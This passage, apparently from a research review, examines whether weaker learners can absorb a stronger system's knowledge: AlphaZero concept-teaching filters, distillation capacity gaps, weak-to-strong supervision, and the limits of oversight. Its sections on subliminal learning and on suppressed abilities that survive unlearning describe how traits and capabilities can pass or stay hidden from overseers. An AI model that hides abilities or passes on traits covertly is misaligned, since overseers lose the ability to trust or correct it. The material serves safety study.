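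In the examples Schut and colleagues show, the student came from iteration 16,000 of training. A network at that stage plays chess poorly. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) made checkpoints from one AlphaZero training run play each other, and the one from step 16,000 lost all 100 games to the one from step 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reviewed the games and found that the weaker version valued the pieces only crudely. Schut and colleagues may have used a different run, but their student was probably at a similar level.

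The filter kept concepts meant for grandmasters only if a student network, something like a beginner, could learn them. A grandmaster has far more of the prerequisites and might learn ideas that this student could not. Unlike a person, though, the student shared its initial weights with the teacher, which may make copying easier.

### The lesson and its controls

Schut and colleagues split each concept's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They then adjusted the student to minimise

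Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)),

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x, and πₜ and πₛ are the policies of teacher and student. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the student's probabilities match the teacher's. For each move, take the teacher's probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then add up the results. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20%, and the student gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. It falls to zero when the two policies agree.

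The test is coarser than the training, because it counts only how often the student ranks the teacher's top move first. It gives no credit for partial learning, such as when a student raises the probability of that move from 5% to 40% but still gives another move 45%.

Both the lesson and the test use the policies without any search, although the concept came from a line that the search chose. McGrath and colleagues point out that the policy's top move is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays after searching. Where the two differ, the student would be learning a move other than the concept's. The grandmasters, by contrast, studied lines from the search itself.

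For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's policy. Students trained on a concept improved much more on unseen prototypes of that concept than students trained on random positions did. This is good evidence that the vectors shown captured something useful. It also makes it less likely that they merely tracked how good a position was, since such a vector would fit almost any position and its prototypes should have taught about as much as random ones.

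But the concept lessons also produced better results on random test positions. Part of their advantage was therefore general, perhaps because the prototypes were richer or harder than the average position. The preprint reports a smaller improvement on random positions than on the concept's own prototypes, so the lessons also seem to have had an effect specific to the concept. The curves cover individual concepts chosen as examples, and the article doesn't state the minimum improvement a concept needed to pass.

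After 50 epochs, or passes through a small training set, the student did as well on the concept's test positions as AlphaZero had done after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play (10,000 to 100,000 in the preprint). Each step of the training run that McGrath and colleagues describe used 4,096 positions, so at that rate even 10,000 iterations would use about 41 million. Such a large difference is not surprising, because AlphaZero had to discover good moves through self-play and improve at every part of the game at once, whereas the student got the answers for one type of position from a trained teacher.

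Schut and colleagues had many concepts to screen, so they used much shorter training runs for this step. They trained each student for only 5 epochs, which they found indicative of how it would do with longer training. A concept that a student learns slowly could have failed the screening because training was too short.

The experiment also taught the student networks each concept separately. In another experiment, Schut and colleagues statistically linked concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. Students that learned one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, after adjusting for differences in difficulty. So some concepts that failed the filter might have passed if the students had first learned a related concept.

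### Testing for novelty

A concept can be new to an early checkpoint and familiar to every chess club. The concepts that passed the teachability test therefore faced a test of novelty, which again compared AlphaZero's games with human games. From each set of activations, Schut and colleagues derived a list of basis vectors, the building blocks from which the activations can be put together. They then measured how closely the first k vectors on each list could reproduce the concept vector. The novelty score is

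min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where uᵢʰ and uᵢᵃ are the human and AlphaZero basis vectors, and the weights βᵢ and γᵢ take whatever values make each error smallest.

Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4), the first human basis vector lies along the first axis, and AlphaZero's lies along the second. The human vector can reproduce only the 3, which leaves a squared error of 4² = 16, while AlphaZero's can reproduce only the 4, which leaves 3² = 9. The score is 16 − 9 = 7, so AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every value of k they tried.

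The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained. Out of 1,000 candidates, the teachability stage leaves 24 and the novelty test about 17. A positive score is a fairly weak sign of novelty, because a concept can get one even when the human basis describes it well, as long as AlphaZero's basis describes it slightly better. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's own games, which may favour its basis.

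### What the missing 97.6% could be

The teachability stage removed almost all of the discarded concepts. Schut and colleagues describe it in one sentence of the published paper, saying that they chose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2 and that this filtered out 97.6% of the concepts. They do not report how many of the rejected concepts the student already knew, how many were useless, or how many were too hard. The appendix to the 2023 preprint describes the teaching in more detail but does not give these numbers either.

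Taken literally, the sentence means that for 97.6% of the candidates, no suitable checkpoint had an overlap below 0.2. This is puzzling because McGrath and colleagues found that an untrained AlphaZero spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the possible moves. With about 25 moves to choose from, it would agree with the final version roughly 4% of the time. The researchers should therefore nearly always find a student under this rule if they go back far enough. They wanted a student that understands chess, so they may have excluded the earliest checkpoints. Alternatively, the 97.6% may cover the whole teachability stage, including concepts that a student tried and failed to learn.

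If the literal reading is right, the figure has little to do with difficulty. The filter discarded these concepts because even a weak network already chose the same move as AlphaZero on at least a fifth of the prototypes, and no student was trained on them. But an overlap of 0.2 is a low threshold for counting a concept as already known, since a checkpoint can exceed it and still choose a different move on 70 of 100 prototypes. Many chess positions also have an obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, which a weak network can find without having learned the plan behind it. The rejected concepts could therefore include a good deal of real knowledge that students would have learned easily.

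On the other reading, an unknown number of the rejected concepts were too hard for the student to learn, and these matter most to the worry about hidden capabilities. For every 24 concepts that passed the teachability test, 976 did not. If 2.5% of those 976 were real but too hard, the filter removed about as many genuine concepts as it kept. If the share was 10%, it removed about four for each one it kept. If the share was zero, it removed only noise, duplicates and knowledge that the student already had at least in part. The published figures are compatible with all three shares.

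Many of the candidate vectors may be duplicates. In an analysis linking related concepts, Schut and colleagues started with 1,371 vectors, including some for human concepts, and dropped 580 that were almost perfectly correlated with others. If the original candidates overlapped as much, the 976 rejected vectors would represent far fewer distinct ideas.

Researchers could partly test whether the teachability filter is biased against novel knowledge by calculating the novelty score for the rejected concepts. The score needs only the concept vector and stored activations, so they would not have to train any more students. Of the concepts that passed the teachability test, 72.9% also passed the novelty test. If a clearly higher share of the rejected concepts did so, the filter would be biased against novel knowledge. A similar or lower share would be evidence against such a bias, although the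 result would be hard to interpret if the rejected set contained a lot of noise.

### Human concepts inside chess networks

Some of the rejected concepts were probably familiar, because AlphaZero's network represents much of ordinary chess knowledge. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a concept from a layer's activations. Using positions from human games, they tested parts of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 concepts of their own. The probes could largely predict many of these concepts, including whether a player is in check and how much material each side has, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy began to rise sharply around step 32,000 of training.

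Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose over about the first ten layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in later layers. They suggest that the later layers either choose the move or compute features outside their list of concepts. Layer 19 is therefore a reasonable place to look for machine-unique knowledge, though an unexplained pattern may still turn out to be familiar to humans.

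In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in a different kind of network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They adapted the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues to six human concepts, such as control of the centre, and compared them with two other kinds of probe. In the early layers, the best probes recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%.

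Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. But human concepts would also appear to fade if the network discarded information after using it, or stored it in a form that their probes read poorly. A network about to output a move no longer needs a separate record of who controls the centre. Schut and colleagues obtained their 92% at AlphaZero's layer 19 with puzzles from the same test suite, though they compared good and bad lines of play, while Lomasov and colleagues compared positions with and without a concept. Still, the contrast in results suggests that the fading of human concepts depends on the network and on how researchers measure it.

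Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate there, depending on the concept and the method. A direction that captures a concept in familiar positions may therefore capture it less well in unfamiliar ones. The AlphaZero filter may miss this problem, because its held-out prototypes came from the same pool of games as its lessons.

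The evidence is mixed on whether depth in a network measures difficulty. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the desired Elo rating as input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most lay deeper in the network. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 layers out of eight.

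But the same shift, though smaller, occurred for quiet moves and even for blunders. Harder puzzles also didn't produce a bigger shift, since checkmates in one, two and three moves gave similar results. So a concept's depth in the network is a poor guide to whether a student would find it too hard.

### Extensions and a filter without a student

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because Google DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code or games, but they could try it on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Lomasov and colleagues later adopted the concept vectors but did not test whether a student could learn them. According to *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), few studies have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman game-playing systems to teach people.

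*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) filters chess ideas without a weaker learner. In its method, BinProp, a language model proposes a motif as a short program that checks whether a position has some feature, such as the player to move being ahead in material. BinProp tests the motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps the motif if the feature is present in a larger share of the winning positions, by more than one percentage point, and if the motif does not largely duplicate a better one. Eight language models made 100 attempts each and ended up with 192 motifs in total.

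BinProp explains a move by picking the motifs that best separate the positions that follow it from those that follow a weaker move. Press and Golubev then test the motifs on unseen positions, including some that closely resemble the good ones but in which the advantage has gone. On a scale from 0 to 1, BinProp's explanations averaged 0.24, and those the models wrote directly averaged 0.08. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations 60% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval is 49% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance.

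Because BinProp applies its tests one at a time, a researcher can see whether a motif failed because the program did not run, because it did not separate wins from losses, or because it repeated something already on the list. The AlphaZero filter provides no such record. BinProp has a different limitation, which is that it can test only ideas that a language model has proposed and written as programs. Its score measures whether a motif is associated with good positions but not, as Press and Golubev note, whether the motif reproduces the chess engine's internal reasoning, which an overseer would also want to know.

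## Distillation experiments: why weaker students fail to learn from stronger teachers

The AlphaZero figures don't show how many of the rejected concepts were too hard for the student. Distillation experiments give some idea of how to interpret a failure, because researchers have taught the same students with different teachers and material. These changes often determine whether the student learns, so failure doesn't depend only on how hard the knowledge is.

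### Where the capacity gap came from

Engineers distil large networks into small ones to save computing costs. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that larger, more accurate models were often no better as teachers, because small students could not mimic them. Stopping the large teacher's training early reduced the problem, so a less fully trained version of the same network could teach better.

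Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019). The large network teaches a medium-sized "teacher assistant", which then teaches the small student. *Inplace knowledge distillation with teacher assistant for improved training* (2021) compares this to a university professor teaching a schoolteacher, who then teaches primary school children. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that this produced better students, whereas Cho and Hariharan had found that a sequence of distillation steps did not help. Neither remedy changes the student, so when either works, the student alone can't have caused the original failure.

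### The gap in language models

Busbridge and colleagues' kernel model offers one explanation of the gap. They also measured the gap in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They scored each model by its cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. As the teachers improved, the students improved at first, then levelled off and eventually got worse.

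The formula fitted to the results splits a student's cross-entropy into the teacher's cross-entropy and a penalty for how badly the student mimics the teacher. If a better teacher lowers the first part by 0.2 but raises the penalty by 0.3, the student ends up 0.1 worse. In all the measurements, the student's predictions diverged further from the teacher's as the teacher became more capable.

The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. A small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training were equally good for the student if they predicted text equally well. This fits Cho and Hariharan's success with early stopping, and it means that a size difference alone is a poor predictor of whether distillation will fail.

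Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data, students trained directly on text did at least as well as distilled ones. So a student that gets worse under a stronger teacher may not have reached the limit of what it can learn. But cross-entropy averages over all kinds of text, so it could hide a small student's failure to acquire particular abilities by either method.

### Small students and long reasoning

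A student can also train on the reasoning traces of a stronger language model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested which traces students learn best from. They used ten students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

In one comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones, in which it tried several approaches and went back when one failed. In the other comparison, the teachers had 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved, so that differences would come from the reasoning. These are the average scores, across five mathematics tests, of the six students from the Qwen2.5 family:

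| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The effect of long reasoning is fairly clear. Every student up to 3 billion parameters scored lower after training on long reasoning than on short reasoning, while every student from 7 billion up scored higher. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and for two of them the difference was less than 2 points. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer on it raises the average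 by about 0.7 points.

Students of the same size also differed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble learning from long reasoning and large teachers than a general model of that size. Li and colleagues suspect that the general model lacked the prerequisite knowledge. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, generally had more trouble than models further trained to follow instructions. Whether a filter keeps a lesson could therefore depend on which of two equally large students the researchers pick.

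Some students may have learned the style of the reasoning more than its substance. In the students' predictions, training most shifted the rankings of stylistic words such as "wait" and "But". In one example, a small student trained on long solutions kept repeating itself and failed to stop.

Solutions that worked poorly as the only training material apparently helped when mixed in small amounts with others. The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 45.9 when a fifth of the solutions were long and the rest short, compared with 40.3 for long solutions alone and 43.4 for short ones alone. A similar mixture of large-teacher and small-teacher solutions scored 45.8, about 6 points above either alone.

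### Whether the lessons taught anything

Li and colleagues compared students only after training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen students and also tested them before training. In most cases, the students did worse after distillation than before it, whichever teacher they had.

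A teachability filter would therefore have rejected most of these lessons, though the mathematics was not necessarily too hard. These students had already learned much of it, and the training seems to have disturbed what they knew. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open, but found that students whose parameters had been updated fewer times lost less. They also traced the apparent success of one earlier remedy for the capacity gap largely to training settings that produced fewer updates, which is a reason for caution about other remedies, including mixing.

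To find tasks on which students had more to learn, they then chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 points above the students'. Distillation now usually helped. With teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, it helped consistently on 11 tasks. On 8 of those, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, as a capacity gap would predict. In the comparison of long and short reasoning, only 2 of 10 tasks showed the corresponding pattern.

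Even the 8 may include chance results, because the test sets were small and most training runs were not repeated. When Kajitsuka and colleagues ran four representative tasks with three random seeds each, no capacity gap was consistent across seeds. Where the two teachers differed greatly in skill, as in sorting words alphabetically, the stronger teacher's students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's.

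In this second experiment, each teacher used every problem it had solved, as an engineer would, so the stronger teacher usually supplied more examples. Another comparison, limited to problems both teachers had solved, suggested that these extra examples accounted for most of the stronger teacher's advantage. For a filter, then, a stronger teacher may help mainly by providing more material.

### Matching the material to the student

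Dang and colleagues varied how familiar the training material was to the student. For each of 12,000 problems, they collected solutions from two strong teachers and calculated each solution's probability under the student model. One training set used the most probable solution to each problem, and another used the least probable.

After one pass through the data, students of every size scored higher on nearly all ten tests when trained on the familiar solutions. After five passes, the 3-billion-parameter student still scored higher on all ten with the familiar solutions. But the 7-billion-parameter student did better with the unfamiliar solutions on six tests and worse on three, and the 8-billion-parameter student did better with them on nine. A filter that measured learnability after one pass would have selected the familiar solutions for these two larger students, even though the unfamiliar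 ones worked better on most tests after five.

The students differed in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and the 8-billion-parameter model came from a later generation than the 3-billion-parameter one. Still, the reversal over time occurred within the same student, which lends some support to the concern that the AlphaZero screening, at 5 epochs per student, was too short.

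The order of teaching may matter too. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, arranged problems from easy to hard and brought in stronger teachers as the problems got harder. They report that this consistently worked better than ordinary distillation, and also better than changing only the problem order or only the teachers.

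Their explanation is that the best teacher depends on how hard the material is. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on problems of all levels:

| Teacher's parameters | Student's score after easy problems | Student's score after hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.8% | 39.4% |
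| 3 billion | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| 7 billion | 43.2% | 42.4% |

The middle teacher was best for easy problems and the largest was best for hard ones, but the two differed by less than 1 percentage point, which is too small to support a strong conclusion. The student also predicted the largest teacher's solutions to hard problems most easily, the opposite of what one would expect if strong teachers were hard to imitate. The benefit of the full method is better evidence that order matters than this explanation is.

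One failed attempt to teach a student something is therefore weak evidence that it is unlearnable. Training on long solutions instead of short ones lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by 7 points but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's by nearly 14. The experiments suggest that a filter using one small student and little training time might tend to favour knowledge that can be expressed in a few familiar steps.

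However, none of these studies tracked individual pieces of knowledge. They averaged results over many problems and did not check whether the student failed to learn some of them no matter how they were taught. Researchers would need that check to distinguish knowledge that is too hard for the student from knowledge that was badly taught.

### When student and teacher are related

A filter can also be too lenient. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained student sometimes shows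 a large increase in how often it names cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. The likely reason is that models with the same base start with the same parameters. Training one to match the other's outputs on any subject then tends to move its parameters toward the other's, which can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

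Skills can pass this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in phrases and then had it answer 11,000 general instructions, leaving out anything related to counting or spelling. In their best set-up, training on these answers raised the letter-counting score of a student with the same base model as the teacher from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a student with a different base model scored 9.8% before this kind of training and 9.5% after it. That student was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

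A person who read those 11,000 answers would learn nothing about counting letters, so a related student's success does not guarantee that the lesson contains the knowledge in a form anyone else could use.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added parameters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when training all the parameters of a small model.

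The evidence on unrelated students is also mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent.

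Tang and colleagues measured how much relatedness between teacher and student mattered when students trained on lists of numbers. Among small models from one family, 97% of students that shared everything with their teacher, including initial parameters and the order of training data, developed a stronger preference than any comparison student. Their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the initial parameters and data order both differed, only 19% did, and the median gain was under 1 point.

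AlphaZero's student was an earlier checkpoint of its teacher. One may infer that it could have passed concepts that an unrelated network, or a person, would not have learned from the same positions. Nobody has tested this in chess, and there are several reasons to expect a modest effect:

- Tang and colleagues found that early checkpoints generally acquired less from a late teacher than later checkpoints did. In one set of experiments, the earliest students acquired almost nothing.
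- AlphaZero's student learned from its teacher's full probabilities. When Tang and colleagues taught with full probabilities, related students had no consistent advantage, although their teachers' probabilities for animal names may have given the preference away more directly.
- The students that Schut and colleagues trained on random positions were also earlier checkpoints learning from AlphaZero's probabilities. A general hidden transfer should have helped them too, yet they improved much less on the concepts.

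Despite the last point, a related student could still learn a concept more easily from the concept's own positions than an unrelated one would. Researchers could check by training a chess network of similar strength, but with different initial random parameters, on the same positions. If it failed to learn many of the concepts that the checkpoint had learned, the original filter was probably too lenient a test of what people could learn.

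### Abilities the teacher does not display

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's outputs, so the student may not learn abilities that those outputs do not show. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* while trying to remove unwanted abilities from language models. Developers can train a model to stop displaying an ability, which is called unlearning, but the model usually retains the ability and displays it again after a little further training.

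Lee and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They distilled the result into a randomly initialized network of the same design. This student picked up the English but not the suppressed Korean. When they trained both models on Korean text, the suppressed model relearned Korean quickly, while the student learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found much the same with arithmetic, where they kept addition and subtraction and suppressed multiplication and division.

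Another of their experiments shows that models with nearly identical outputs can differ in how quickly they can be taught a language. They trained two students to match a teacher that had never been trained on Korean. One student started with random parameters, and the other was the original bilingual model. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. A little training on Korean then restored the bilingual model's ability far faster than it taught the student that had started with random parameters.

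This seriously limits oversight, because a fresh student cannot learn an ability from a model's outputs if the model does not display it. Teaching in the AlphaZero filter also relied on outputs, so finding a concept inside a network does not solve the problem if the network's choices do not reflect that concept.

When suppression is incomplete, traces of the ability may reach the student. One unlearning method left the arithmetic model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and distillation gave less protection in that case. Subliminal learning might also let a related student pick up an ability its teacher hides, but Lee and colleagues did not test this; their bilingual student already knew Korean before distillation.

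### Admitting only the skills that help a given student

In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) built a filter of this general kind for AI agents. An agent here is a language model working through a harness, software that gives it tools and limits how many actions it can take. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, studied how a weaker one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed at tasks such as renaming files and restocking an inventory. The stronger model then wrote skills, short procedures in plain language. The weaker model reads them as advice while it works, and its parameters don't change.

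A skill enters the student's library only if it passes a test on one to four practice tasks. Its score is

U(s) = average of [Y(x, with s) − Y(x, without s)] over the practice tasks x,

where Y is 1 if the student completes the task and 0 if it does not. A student that completes three of four tasks with the skill and two without it gives a score of 0.25, and any score above zero is enough.

This is a low bar. If the student has a 75% chance of completing each task with or without a skill, a four-task test would still accept the skill about a third of the time.

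In four runs, the student completed 75.0% of new tasks without skills, 81.0% with skills from a teacher that saw only the student's failures, and 86.5% with skills from a teacher that also built a profile of the student and tested its guesses about the student's weaknesses. When Liu and Wu gave the teacher deliberately false profiles, none of its 48 candidate skills passed. The false information is a more likely reason than the difficulty of the tasks, because the same teacher had written useful skills for the same student when given an accurate profile.

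The inventory task shows how much a student's success can depend on the way a procedure is written. The student here was another model, Qwen3-8B, in a harness that allowed at most ten rounds of action. The teacher without a profile wrote a plan that checked the stock of each item separately, and the student never completed the task with it. The teacher with a profile told the student to fetch all the stock levels in one query, which suited the limit on actions, and the success rate rose to 92%.

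Skills admitted for one student were also less useful to another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.8-Flash each did better with their own library than with the other's. This is no drawback when the goal is to improve a particular agent, but it makes the library a poor record of what the teacher can do. The smallest students that Liu and Wu tried could not use the procedures at all, so a filter built around one of them might admit almost nothing, however capable the teacher.

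## Weak-to-strong experiments: drawing out abilities the supervisor lacks

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one by labelling its training examples. In most experiments the stronger model ends up outperforming its supervisor, so a supervisor can draw out an ability without first acquiring it.

### Measuring what a weak supervisor can draw out

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the standard experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model in place of the people. The experiment has three steps:

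1. Train a small model on true labels. This is the supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

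If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

The supervisor was also trained on true labels, so its score already includes the benefit of that training. The gap between its score and the ceiling is roughly what the small model failed to learn from correct examples. A positive PGR therefore means that the supervisor drew out some ability in the strong model that the supervisor had not gained from its own training, although longer or better training might have taught it more.

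### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only to continue text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

They converted 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no form. The PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student much larger. It increased with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students.

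In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, helped in chess, much as teacher assistants sometimes help in distillation, but made little difference on the language tasks.

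The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. It is the closest of the three to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train their assistants. It also gave the worst results. PGR was typically about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. Training the student on the text of the conversations first, without the preferences, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

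The language results may overstate how well weak supervision draws out abilities the supervisor lacks. When Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the tasks as after full training, so the ability was not hard to draw out. The models had probably also seen similar questions in their training text. Knowledge that a system worked out for itself, like AlphaZero's, may be harder to draw out, though one test with images suggests that it is sometimes possible. Models that had learned from unlabelled pictures did much better than AlexNet, an old image classifier, after training on its labels.

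### Letting the student disagree

A student that trains on faulty labels may learn the faults. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. Instead of training towards the supervisor's label alone, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer,

where α is usually 0.5 and the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With the confidence loss, the target is half of 30% plus half of 100%, or 65%, which still favours "yes".

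With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The method reinforces the student's beliefs whether or not they are right. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a case where it backfired. They also tried a more selective approach, in which the strong model learns to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it gives itself a high enough chance of knowing, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. These are the PGRs with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a student with 14 billion parameters:

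| Questions | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA (common-sense reading) | 21% | 27% | 35% |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor. The selective method did best on all three datasets, but on two of them it recovered at most slightly more than a third of the gap.

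### Why students miss some of their supervisors' mistakes

Surprisingly, a student trained to imitate a supervisor can outperform it. Burns and colleagues point out that if the student perfectly fitted an unlimited number of the supervisor's labels, it would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple case in which the student learns something the supervisor cannot. Each example contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both. To illustrate, suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats in 100 photographs, of which 40 show only a face, 40 show a face and a tail, and 20 show only a tail. The supervisor can tell the animals apart by face but not by tail. It labels 80 photographs correctly and guesses the other 20, so it is right about 90% of the time.

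The student can read both faces and tails. In the 40 photographs that show both, the supervisor gives correct labels because it can read the faces, and the student can use those labels to learn what the tails mean. The student can then classify the photographs that show only a tail. The supervisor has drawn out an ability that it lacks and, in this model, could never learn.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a student can reach almost zero error on new examples while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. But if it trains until it reproduces every label, it also memorises the supervisor's guesses, and its error on new examples rises back to near the supervisor's.

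The proof requires enough examples that contain both signals. If tails never appeared with faces, the supervisor could only guess the labels for tails, and the student would learn nothing from those guesses. A capability may be just as hard to draw out if it never occurs alongside anything an overseer can judge.

The type of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. Random guesses have no pattern to learn, but a supervisor that labelled every long-tailed animal a cat would give the student a simple rule to copy. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, students outperformed their supervisors by more when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

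The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 75%, they must share mistakes on at least 15%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students shared fewer mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced the number further.

When the gap between the models was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up more of the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that point requires true labels.

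People may be easier to imitate than small language models are. A model trained on human writing has seen many human mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warn that it might learn to predict what a person would answer instead of giving its own best answer. Their results could therefore overstate how well human supervision would work.

### What the supervisor has to contribute

Training on a weak supervisor's labels can change how a student represents a task, as well as what it answers. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear probes to predict the right answer from the student's activations. The probes were 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels, so this training had made the right answer easier to extract despite the errors in the labels. Training the full model on true labels gave 82% accuracy.

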